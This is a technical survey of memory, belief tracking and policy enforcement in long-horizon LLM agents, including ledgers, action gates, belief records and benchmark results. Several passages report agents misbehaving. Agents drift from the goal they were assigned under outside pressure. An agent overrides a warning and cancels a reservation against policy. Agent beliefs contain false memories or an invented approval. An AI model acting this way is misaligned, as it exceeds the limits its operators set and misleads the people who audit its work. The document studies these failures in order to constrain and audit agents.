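Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system message told them to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. No stock served both aims. The researchers measured drift at each step $t$ as

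$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ and $B_{\text{other}}$ are the sums in stocks that serve the assigned goal and the competing one. When the agent has invested its whole budget, this is simply the share in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B hardly drifted. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In a longer version where the assigned goal switched partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. The other models typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

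Editing an agent's goal record may not correct its behavior. In a further test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system message after 15 steps and left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. With reasoning switched on, Claude usually adopted it. So even if a finance manager corrected G1 and the harness put the new version in every prompt, some models would still follow the pattern of their earlier actions.

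Models' opinions also shift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. The debates were designed to change the model's position, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary work. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The models changed fewer answers after doing their own web research, from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

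A model may be right to change its answer after reading a good argument. But the change leaves no entry for an auditor to check, whereas a store that keeps old versions would record a new account number. Asking the model what it now thinks is not a dependable substitute for that record. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position. After web research, GPT-5 changed 9.9% of these choices but only 1.7% of its stated answers.

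### Search agents that loop or stop too early

An agent searching a large collection of documents has to remember what it has found, what it still needs and what it has already tried. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, treat this as a special case of the partially observable decision process. The hidden state is the whole collection, an action is a search or other tool call, and each result shows a fragment. The best agent maximises

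$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Success} - \lambda \sum_t \text{Cost}(a_t)\Big]$$

where $\text{Success}$ is one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost of each action $a_t$ counts. It should therefore stop when another search is no longer worth its cost.

Real agents often stop at the wrong time. One agent spent all ten of its rounds alternating between two ways of framing a question about a gold rush. Another had to find out who performed at a birthday concert. It searched once, didn't find the name and declared the question unanswerable, although the answer was in the collection. Others drifted to a related topic and never returned to the question.

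Kausik and colleagues replaced the growing history with a short belief record. After each search, a separate model call extracts new facts, marks which questions they answer and adds any new questions. The harness puts this record in the next prompt and discards the raw result. To see how much the record contributed, the researchers also ran the agents with no memory beyond the question and the latest result. The table shows accuracy on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts from Wikipedia. ReAct and IRCoT are two common ways of alternating reasoning with search.

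| Agent | Full history | No memory | Belief record in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 14.4% | 9.0% | 25.9% |
| ReAct | 29.6% | 12.2% | 36.8% |

Across four agent designs and three sets of questions, the free-text record scored higher than the original design in ten of twelve cases and slightly lower in two. IRCoT even answered questions about code better with no memory (31.7%) than with its full history (27.3%), which suggests that the accumulated text was lowering its accuracy.

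The harness also has a stopping rule. If successive searches share many words and retrieve few new passages for several rounds, the harness makes the agent answer from its belief record. For IRCoT on the code questions, this cut token use by 39% and raised accuracy by 16.2 points, though part of the accuracy gain may come from the belief record rather than the stopping rule. Asking the model whether it was stuck worked badly. With a cautious prompt it kept searching and used 159% more tokens than the original agent, and with a neutral one it stopped too soon and accuracy fell by 5 points. All of these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the benefit for current models is unknown.

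### Whether stronger models and longer windows are enough

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and the problem may be shrinking. The newer models in the investment test resisted pressure that had swayed GPT-4o-mini, and Mittal found that reliability per step rises with model size. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour such as flattery, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 sixth on opening replies but 14th when it continues a real conversation. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, ranks fourth on opening replies and fifth on continued conversations. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after several revisions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. Longer context windows also postpone compaction, which is one cause of lost plans and rules.

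Other recent tests still find a decline. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests in *ToolTurns* (2026) and 68.6% on the second follow-up, although the judge did not see evidence from earlier requests and may have marked down some correct answers. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested whether six models could keep a long interactive story consistent. The best, GPT-5.2, was still consistent after 20 turns in only 42% of runs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave 17 frontier models long command-line tasks, and the best, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3%. Many runs timed out, and others ended early because the agent had not checked its work properly. The benchmark does not separate lost plans from other causes of failure, but it does show that models other than GPT-4o-mini also stop too early.

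A longer context window helps only if the agent fails because the window fills up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that collapsed into loops it rarely escaped. These collapses did not clearly correlate with the context window filling up. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) found that using a stronger model did not remove the risk of relying on an instruction given near the start of a long conversation. Its harness stores an obstacle's position outside the context, and its tools check the robot arm's route against that record before the arm moves.

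## Can beliefs be copied straight from tool results?

Some beliefs can be copied straight from tool results. When a tool returns a record with fixed fields, such as an invoice with an amount and a due date, ordinary program code can copy those fields into a store without using a model to interpret them. This gives a typed ledger, in which each entry has a fixed place and type of value, such as a date, a sum of money or one of a few allowed labels. LedgerAgent, a design from June 2026, keeps such a ledger for customer-service agents and checks their actions against it. By default, it makes no extra model calls.

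### From tool result to ledger entry

A developer first writes a path map with one rule for each reading tool, specifying where the tool's result belongs. In the airline domain, the details of reservation SI5UKW go to `ledger.reservations.SI5UKW` and the customer's profile goes to `ledger.user`. The rules follow the tools' format and apply to every task in the domain.

For the invoice agent, a path map could send the invoice tool's output to `ledger.invoices.1041` and the supplier register's to `ledger.suppliers.northgate`. If the ledger had a path for emails, an email with a new bank account for Northgate would go there. The email could not overwrite the account ending in 3310, because only a lookup in the supplier register writes to that field.

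Only successful reads change these entries. Failed lookups, customer statements, the model's conclusions and the agent's own actions do not. For example, when the agent changes a reservation, the harness adds the event to a history list, but the reservation's fields keep their old values until the agent reads them again. This prevents the ledger from recording a change that the agent expected but that never happened, such as a payment the bank accepted and later returned.

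The drawback is that after every write, the stored belief is out of date until the agent makes a new observation. An agent that had just paid invoice 1042 would still see it as unpaid, and a check that looked only at that field would allow a second payment. According to the LedgerAgent paper, the gate can ask for more evidence or abstain in such cases, but the agent still has to make the observation.

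*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that tracks which of a coding agent's file readings may be out of date. The code keeps one counter for each file and another for the whole repository, and raises them whenever the agent makes an edit. Each ledger entry stores both counts from the moment the agent read the file. If either count has changed since then, the entry appears in the prompt as possibly stale. The counters track only the agent's own edits, so the ledger would miss changes that somebody else made to the files.

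LedgerAgent's harness prints the ledger into the prompt, so the model does not have to piece together the current fields from the conversation.

### Allow, revise or block

The gate exists because many tools do not enforce the rules for using them. The airline tasks come from τ²-bench, a test in which a second model plays the customer and a program checks the final state of the database. Its cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on these tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

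LedgerAgent attaches checks to each tool that changes something. A check is a short program that compares the proposed call with fields in the ledger, and it has three possible verdicts:

- **Allow:** the harness carries out the call.
- **Revise:** the harness drops the call and tells the model what to correct.
- **Block:** the harness refuses the call because the recorded facts give no valid basis for it.

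In a retail task, for example, a customer returned a $989.70 tablet and wanted the refund on his Mastercard. He had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file, so the gate sent the call back for revision. The agent explained the rule, the customer agreed to a refund to the gift card, and the corrected call went through.

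The developers also trace a call that the gate blocked:

1. A simulated customer, Amelia Rossi, asks to cancel reservation SI5UKW for a refund and says she will not accept a refusal. The ledger is empty.
2. The agent reads the reservation and her profile. The code records a basic economy ticket from Miami to Phoenix, booked on 11 May 2024, without insurance.
3. The model calls the cancellation tool anyway.
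4. The gate confirms that the reservation is hers and looks for one of the four grounds for cancelling: business class, insurance, a booking made within the last 24 hours, or a flight the airline has cancelled. It finds none, so the harness refuses the call and sends the model the reason.
5. Rossi demands that the agent add insurance retroactively or call a supervisor. The agent reads the reservation again, explains that neither the insurance nor the cancellation is possible, and escalates her case to a person.

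The run passed because the correct outcome was an unchanged database. However, the trace lists no lookup of the flights' status, so the check apparently treated a missing entry as evidence that the airline had not cancelled them. That did no harm here, but the same check could turn away a customer whose flight the airline had cancelled. A ledger needs some way to distinguish claims that were checked and found false from claims that were never checked.

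### Why one successful run is not enough

An airline needs its agent to follow the cancellation policy every time. The usual measure for this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent passes task $i$ in $c_i$ of $n$ trials, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

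where $N$ is the number of tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials in which every trial passed. With four trials and $k = 4$, a task counts only if the agent passed it all four times.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Its pass^1 is 80%, but its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Another agent might always solve four tasks out of five and never solve the fifth. Its pass^1 and pass^4 are both 80%. The second agent is easier to use safely because its operator can find out which tasks not to give it.

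Reddy and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini four gates that read the airline's database directly, without a ledger, and ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times.

| | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

The gates raised the share of single runs that passed (pass^1) by about two fifths, but more than tripled the share of tasks that passed all five times. A second set of 15 trials per task gave almost the same gain in pass^1. With GPT-5.2, the gates raised pass^1 from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and treat the result as only suggestive.

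### Gains in airline, losses in telecom

LedgerAgent tested six models on airline, retail, telecom and telehealth tasks, with four trials per task. On average, its design had a higher pass^k than an ordinary agent that keeps everything in its prompt, and the gains were largest at higher $k$.

Individual results differed widely from the average. With GLM-5 on airline tasks, adding the ledger raised the success rate from 66.5% to 76.0%, or 19 more successful runs out of 200. With Kimi K2.5 on telecom tasks, it lowered the rate from 90.8% to 76.5%, or 65 fewer successful runs out of 456.

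In telecom, unlike the other domains, the customer has tools too, an arrangement that *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) calls "dual-control". The agent manages the carrier's systems while the customer changes settings on the phone, and agents do much worse this way than when they work without a user. LedgerAgent's developers say that telecom is especially sensitive to "state drift", since both sides can change the shared database. They argue that a ledger should therefore help there, and they report better telecom results for actions that change something. But drift can also make a ledger harmful. If the customer changes a setting after the agent has read it, the ledger still shows the old value as a fact. The ledger also leaves out what the customer tells the agent, which is largely how the agent learns about the phone.

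Missing actions may be another part of the explanation. Among failed telecom runs with three of the models, including Kimi, 98.7% lacked a required action, such as granting a permission or transferring the customer. A gate can only block actions, so it cannot make the agent take a missing one. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, did not run their gate on telecom. The model they examined, Qwen3-235B, made changes outside the correct solution in 54% of the tasks, mostly by switching on roaming, but the state of the account permitted every one of these changes. None of this fully explains why Kimi did worse with the ledger than without it.

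A fairly direct remedy for drift is to check the live records immediately before a write. *Global Coherence* (2026) altered telecom tasks so that, for instance, a fact in the carrier's records changed after the agent had read it. On seven of these tasks, an agent without checks committed the targeted violation in 14 of the 34 runs where it was possible, and its average score was 0.63. When code checked three policy conditions against the current records, the violations disappeared and the score rose to 0.86. The checks never rejected a correct action in the unaltered tasks. They covered only the carrier's side, so they would not have caught a false belief about the customer's phone.

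Dual control may also hurt methods that have no ledger. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents written lessons from earlier attempts. This too improved airline and retail scores, but telecom scores fell slightly, and the paper suggests dual control as a possible reason for the drop.

### Is it the ledger or the gate that helps?

LedgerAgent makes two changes at once, showing the ledger to the model and using it in the gate. Zhang and colleagues tested similar changes separately on the airline tasks, with Qwen3-235B as the agent. In the first version, the harness added the relevant facts to tool results, along with a note of which actions the rules already excluded, but let every call through. In the second, it answered a forbidden call with a warning the first time, then carried it out if the agent repeated it. In the third, a gate refused all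 forbidden calls. They ran each version 100 times.

| Version | Runs passed | Runs with a wrong change to the database | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

Showing the information produced most of the improvement in success, and the differences among the last three rows are too small to rank them. The gate's advantage is in the last column. In one run with the overridable warning, a simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent decided to "proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture." When a mistake can't be undone, the difference between four violations and none may matter more than a few points of average success.

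The gate made little difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of this model's ungated runs contained a violation that the gate would have caught, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3.6-35B's errors were mostly wrong details in allowed calls, such as the wrong flight or payment method.

A second comparison comes from the coding ledger, which Wang and colleagues ran on 500 software-repair tasks, first with only the summary in the prompt and then with only the check on proposed commands. The check mostly prevents repeated work. It returns an earlier result when nothing has changed, and warns the agent when it reruns a test without editing anything first.

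| | GPT-5 mini | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 56.2% | 75.8% |
| Summary only | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| Check only | 64.2% | 80.4% |
| Both | 64.2% | 81.0% |

With GPT-5 mini, either part alone was enough. With MiniMax M2.5, most of the gain came from the check, although the summary reduced model calls by almost a third. Each figure comes from one run per task, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. Together, the two studies indicate that the balance depends on the model and the kind of mistake it tends to make.

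### What the ledger leaves out, and what it costs

A typed ledger holds only what tools returned, so it cannot hold several of the entries in the invoice agent's store. It could store the empty search result behind B4, but not the conclusion that nobody has paid invoice 1041. If a colleague of the finance manager writes that she paid the invoice by cheque this morning, the agent should probably wait, but the ledger cannot record her statement until a tool confirms it. The ledger also cannot record doubt, because a payment status field allows only "paid" or "unpaid".

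Copying also preserves errors in the source. If the supplier register has the wrong account number, the ledger will too, and a gate will enforce the mistake. Zhang and colleagues measured how sensitive a gate can be to a faulty record in a simulated procurement project, where the record tracked which steps were done and which depended on others. The agent succeeded in 98% of runs with a correct record, but only 41% with about two errors introduced per run.

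LedgerAgent also requires people to write its path maps and 28 checks by hand, and any rule without a check is left to the model. The prompt grows with the ledger. The developers consider the extra work and longer prompts worthwhile where tools return structured records and clear rules govern the changes, but less so for simple tasks that an ordinary agent already handles reliably.

Hand-written checks can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution. All 161 refusals by their cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by their baggage gate were. A correct refusal does not guarantee success either. In one task, the gate kept refusing the agent's calls, and the agent did not find a permissible alternative. In retail, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, adding gates did not improve results.

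A model can write the checks instead, but someone still has to test them before relying on them. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B turn the airline's policy into 16 rules, which were right in 32 of 33 test cases. When they generated rules again from the same document, using a slightly earlier rule format, the new set would have blocked 10 of 49 correct changes.

### Checking the form of a model's output

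Some tasks require the store to hold a model's conclusions, which code cannot copy from a tool result but can check for form. Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, divide a task into stages, each of which reads only the stored entries it declared in advance. The harness stores a stage's output only if it fits a schema, a description of the fields the output must have. Otherwise, the harness repeats only that stage, with the error included in the prompt.

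One of their test tasks was to find out why a payment service had crashed. The first stage sorted the logs, the second classified anomalies, the third identified the cause, and two more planned a repair and wrote a report. The researchers removed a required field from the third stage's output and measured how many tokens it took to recover. Repeating only that stage took 436 tokens on average. A fixed sequence that reran everything from the third stage onwards took 1,632, and rerunning a single prompt for the whole task took 904.

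The saving applies only to the recovery. A normal run took 2,716 tokens in stages and 904 in the single prompt, so a staged run with one failure still used more tokens than running the single prompt twice. Without interference, only 2 in 100 stage executions failed. All three versions reached the correct answer in all ten runs, so the test cannot show whether the checks improve accuracy.

The better argument for this design is that a person can step in between stages. If the third stage blames the wrong software update, an engineer can read its short output, correct it and continue without rerunning the earlier stages. The schema would not catch that mistake, because it only checks that the required fields are present, such as a type, severity and confidence for each item in the anomaly list, and a wrong diagnosis can have them all. LedgerAgent's entries can be out of date, but each is copied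 from a tool result, whereas Asthana and colleagues' store contains the model's conclusions in the required format.

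## Can an agent act on beliefs written in ordinary language?

A model can write conclusions in plain English that a typed ledger cannot hold, such as "nobody has paid invoice 1041 yet". Kausik and colleagues' search agents mostly did better with a short record of this kind than with their full history. In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) took the idea further and tested it on several kinds of task. Their agent keeps one belief text, rewrites it after every action, and sees nothing else of its past. This makes the text a bottleneck, because what the agent has learned during the run can affect its next action only if the text includes it.

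### Two calls per step

The harness calls the model twice at each step. In one call, the model rewrites its belief:

$$b_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, b_t, a_t, o_t, p_b)$$

In the other, it chooses an action:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, b_{t+1}, p_a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, and $\sim$ means that the harness samples the output from the model's probabilities. The task instructions $p_I$ go into both prompts, while $p_b$ and $p_a$ are short requests for a belief and an action. The model writes the new belief $b_{t+1}$ from the old belief $b_t$, the last action $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that followed. It then chooses the next action from a prompt that leaves out $a_t$, $o_t$ and everything earlier. The agent in *PABU* (2026) has the same two steps.

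The update takes the same three inputs as the decision-theoretic rule for $b_t$, but produces a few sentences instead of a set of probabilities.

Every prompt contains $p_I$, so a limit in the original instructions, such as the finance manager's $5,000 rule, would remain in the prompt after any number of updates. If she added a second limit halfway through, the model would receive it as an observation and would have to copy it from one belief to the next.

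In the word game Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Lidayan and colleagues print part of a game by DeepSeek R1 in which the secret word is GUARD:

1. The belief begins as "This is the start of the game. No beliefs right now."
2. The model makes its first guess. The example omits it, but CRONY fits what follows. The new belief excludes C, O, N and Y, and places R somewhere other than second.
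3. From this belief alone, the model guesses STARE. It learns that S, T and E are not in the word, and that A and R are in the right places.
4. The new belief excludes C, O, N, Y, S, T and E, with A third and R fourth.

The final text includes neither guess, but its letters and positions determine which words are still possible, including GUARD, AWARD and DWARF. The belief is therefore as useful as the full history at this point.

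### What the agent loses without its history

The researchers compared three conditions. One gave the model the full history and asked for no belief, and another gave it only the belief. The third asked for a belief before each action but kept the history too, which helps separate the effect of writing beliefs from the effect of deleting the history. The agents played five games:

| Game | What the agent must find | Steps allowed | Possible answers |
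|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Service | A faulty part | 20 | About 100 |
| Twenty Questions | A thing, such as an animal | 20 | About 1,000 |
| Guess My City | A city | 20 | About 1,000 |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 6 | 2,315 |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 12 | 10,000 |

With only the belief instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Gemini did about as well or better in most games. The DeepSeek models had particular trouble with Customer Service, where the customer answers in free-form sentences and it is less obvious what to keep. The paper's first version used 40 tasks per game, so a success rate near one half has a standard error of about eight points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

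Agents that kept both the belief and the history rarely did better than agents that kept only the history, and sometimes did substantially worse, so writing beliefs did not help in itself. Deleting the history occasionally helped. In Murder Mystery, a sixth game in the first version, Gemini did much better with only its belief. With the full history, it tended to keep collecting clues until it had no steps left to name the culprit.

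A full history grows with every step. After the first few steps, the beliefs were usually much shorter than the history, and in some games they shrank as the model ruled out possibilities. An exception was Twenty Questions, where Gemini added a numbered fact to its belief for every answer. After 15 questions, Gemini's belief contained 15 facts and several paragraphs of analysis, while DeepSeek R1's was a single paragraph.

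Shorter prompts don't always reduce computation, because the agent makes twice as many calls. In games where its success rate held up, R1 used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose an action and 24% fewer per step in total, including belief updates. Gemini used 24% fewer to choose an action but 48% more per step in total.

All five games have a fixed answer that the agent gradually uncovers. The invoice agent changes the situation every time it pays a bill, so these results are probably weaker evidence of how well it could keep its beliefs current.

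### Why the bottleneck helps an inspector

When DeepSeek R1 had both a belief and the history, it tended to ignore the belief and work everything out again. In one Wordle game, its belief correctly gave the pattern S\_ART, but R1 went back through both earlier guesses, reasoned about why the T was in fifth place, and eventually reached the same pattern. Someone reading the belief would have seen an accurate record, but the model made little use of it in choosing its next word.

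Without the history, R1 reasoned directly from the belief. If an invoice agent worked this way, an accountant could find out which account number it had available for its next payment by reading only the instructions and one short text. She would still need separate tests to check whether the agent would act on that number.

The price of this simplicity is the loss in performance, and most of it comes from errors in the beliefs.

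### How one mistake takes over

Lidayan and colleagues found that the model's errors in Wordle and Mastermind had two main sources. Sometimes the model drew a wrong conclusion from new feedback, for instance by assuming that a secret code could not contain the same digit twice, and sometimes it generated a false memory.

In one Mastermind game, the secret code was 4518 and R1's belief correctly allowed twelve codes, all beginning with 45. R1 guessed 4517, and the feedback was that three digits were in the right place and the fourth was not in the code. Of the twelve codes, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit this feedback. But while updating its belief, R1 used a partial match from an earlier guess of 4578, which it had never made. It inferred that the 7 must come last, so its new belief allowed only 4527 and 4537 and excluded the secret code.

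Suppose R1 guesses 4527 next. Only two digits will match, which shows that 4537 is wrong too. An agent with the full history could go back to the result for 4517 and recover 4518 at once. R1's belief no longer contains that result. It lists 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9 as excluded, without showing which exclusions come from real feedback and which from a false memory. New observations can still expose the mistake, but in a game with twelve guesses the agent may not have enough turns left to recover.

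*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the model computes the memory from the history and the action from the memory, so the action cannot use any information about the task that the memory has lost. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the practical result, in which an agent keeps a compact state but loses the evidence behind it. For example, a coding agent might blame one function for a failing test and later find that the function is fine. It then needs to know why it suspected that function and which other explanations it rejected. The paper proposes separating what the agent carries forward by default from the evidence it must be able to recover. The agent's actions can then depend on evidence outside the state it carries forward, but if the harness logs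 each retrieval, an auditor can still see what the agent had read before it acted.

An agent can also get stuck when its belief does not change. In Customer Service, the customer sometimes answered "I'm not sure." This gave no information about the fault, so the model left its belief unchanged. Its next prompt was then nearly the same, and it asked the same question again. This was much less likely when the prompt included the history. The remedy is to record that the agent asked the question, even if the answer was useless.

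Agents working from summaries can also fail to stop when a task is done. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) examined agents whose summaries are repeatedly rewritten from earlier summaries. At the point where a task should end, agents with a short summary stopped in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% for agents with the full history. Agents given the most recent messages instead, within the same length limit as the summary, stopped in 77.2%. The summaries apparently made it unclear what the agent had just finished.

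### Training a model to write better beliefs

Lidayan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the outputs from its more successful attempts become more likely. The final result of a task reveals little about which belief went wrong, so they added belief grading, which rewards individual belief updates.

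The researchers could grade beliefs exactly in Combination Lock, a version of Wordle with three different characters, because a program can calculate which characters are still possible in each position. A second model converted the agent's belief into the same format, and the belief scored one point if the two lists matched and zero otherwise. The agent wrote two beliefs from each prompt so that training could favour the better one. The researchers kept these points separate from the game score because an agent that got points for every belief could collect more by playing slowly. They also stopped grading a game after its first wrong belief so that the model was not penalised again for errors carried over from that belief.

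Before training, the belief-only agent did far worse than the one with the full history. After training with belief grading, it did about 20% better than the same model trained with its full history.

Most tasks have no program that can calculate the correct belief. In ColBench, a collaborative coding test, the agent asks a simulated user up to ten questions about a vaguely described function and then writes the code. Here the grade depends on how well the agent's own model can reconstruct the user's last answer from the new belief:

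$$\log p(o_t \mid b_t, a_t, b_{t+1})$$

The old belief $b_t$ and the question $a_t$ are also available, so the updated belief $b_{t+1}$ scores well if it adds what was new in the answer $o_t$.

According to the paper's introduction, this grading cut the gap to full history from 21% to 8%. In the detailed results, the gap fell from about 12% to 8% when measured by tests passed, and from 20% to 9% when measured by tasks fully solved. The benefit may mostly be faster learning. In the first version, the graded agent passed 45.6% of tests after 50 training steps, compared with 38.4% without grading. After 100 steps, the two were nearly level, at 45.8% and 46.6%.

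Reconstruction also has a blind spot. Suppose the invoice agent's ledger search finds no payment, and it writes "no payment found for invoice 1041, and the manager has approved it." The approval is invented, but the search result is as easy to reconstruct from this belief as from an honest one. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, therefore score in the other direction, which in the same notation is roughly

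$$\log \frac{P(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_t)}{P(b_{t+1})}$$

This measures how much more likely each part of the belief becomes once the evidence is known. The evidence doesn't make the invented approval more likely, so that part adds nothing to the score or lowers it. If the probabilities were perfectly consistent, the two directions would largely agree, but in practice a model predicting a search result can ignore an irrelevant sentence.

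Jeong and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep notes on a user's goals and preferences, combining this grounding score with rewards for task success and useful content. A separate assistant saw only these notes and the latest exchange. As judged by GPT-4.1, 4.3% of the claims in the final notes contradicted the conversation, compared with 11.0% before training and 6.5% after training without the grounding score.

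In the control condition, the assistant had no notes and scored 8.58 out of 10 for user satisfaction. Notes from a model trained only on the accuracy of its final belief lowered that score by 0.30, apparently because mistakes in earlier notes had misled the assistant. Notes from the full method raised it by only 0.05. A belief record may therefore add little in short conversations, and one from a poorly trained model can lower satisfaction.

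### MEM1 and the length of beliefs

A model can also keep its memory and its reasoning in the same text. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write one "internal state" per turn, in which it sums up what it has learned and reasons about what to do next. After each turn, the harness deletes the older states, searches and results. The agent is rewarded only for the final outcome, so it has to learn what to carry forward. Because the deletions can leave it unsure when to stop, the harness also gives it the number of turns remaining.

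In the main test, the agent searches a document collection to answer several unrelated questions in one task. Zhou, Qu and colleagues trained MEM1 on pairs of questions and tested it on up to sixteen at once. MEM1, with 7 billion parameters, answered an average of 1.97 out of 16 correctly, 3.5 times as many as a 14-billion-parameter model that kept its full history. But the larger model had no training on the task, and its average fell from 1.55 correct answers on eight questions to 0.57 on sixteen.

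Lidayan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training all the agents from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried penalizing the longest belief in each run in proportion to how far its length exceeded the average. They applied no penalty below 400 tokens because over-compressed beliefs had significantly harmed performance. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

| Agent | 2 questions | 8 questions | 16 questions | Peak tokens in one call (16 questions) |
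|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.80 | 2.69 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
| MEM1 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL | 0.73 | 2.34 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
| ABBEL with length penalty | 0.67 | 2.13 | 3.45 | 729 |

MEM1 did slightly better than ABBEL with two questions, but ABBEL did clearly better with eight and sixteen. ABBEL also came close to the full-history agent's performance with about a tenth of its peak tokens. The best agent still answered fewer than four of the sixteen questions.

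Lidayan and colleagues think that a separate belief may be easier to reason from because it is shorter. Training can also penalize its length, whereas penalizing the length of MEM1's state would discourage the model from thinking. But ABBEL makes two model calls per step, while MEM1 makes one, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra call from that of the memory's format. The extra call also adds tokens to read. With sixteen questions, ABBEL with the length penalty read about 1,800 tokens per step in total, and MEM1 read about 1,380.

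### Do trained beliefs stay readable?

Training an agent only for success does not require its beliefs to make sense to people. The same model writes and reads the text, so it could in principle drift towards a private shorthand. Lidayan and colleagues inspected beliefs after training and found that they were still readable, and that belief grading made them easier to parse. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because nobody tested whether human readers could understand the beliefs or spot errors in them, and the training runs were short, at 100 to 260 steps.

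*SUMONE* provides indirect evidence that an agent can act on beliefs written in ordinary language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small summariser by hiding parts of an agent's history and rewarding summaries that let a different model recover those parts. The summaries then worked for agents built on several other models, including one from the GPT-6 family. Summaries written in a private code would probably not have transferred so well.

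The printed examples point to a more immediate problem, that a clear belief can be wrong. One question asked whether the building at 200 West Street was taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. An agent trained with the length penalty recorded that "the building at 110 West 7th Street" was taller, an address that was not in the question. Its belief had also dropped the list of questions still to answer, which the agent trained without the penalty kept.

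In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", both models had effectively ruled it out after 15 questions. R1 was looking for a strapless bridal garment and Gemini for a formal shirt with short sleeves. Gemini listed the short sleeves as a fact, and a reader cannot tell from the list whether the agent received a bad answer or misunderstood a good one. A reader can inspect such beliefs but cannot audit them unless the harness logs the deleted history.

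Faulty reasoning is easier to spot in MEM1's mixed text than in ABBEL's beliefs, which often contain only the conclusion. In one example, MEM1 uses the release years of two films to conclude that one director is older than the other. The conclusion does not follow, and a reader can see the mistake because MEM1's internal state includes the reasoning.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the ABBEL games with 2026 models, but two studies make related comparisons. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B summarise its own history, its score on a search benchmark fell from 0.52 to 0.44, and the share of software problems it solved fell from 63% to 56%. Their trained summariser recovered about half of each loss. These agents also kept their recent messages, so their scores might have fallen further if they had only the summary to work from.

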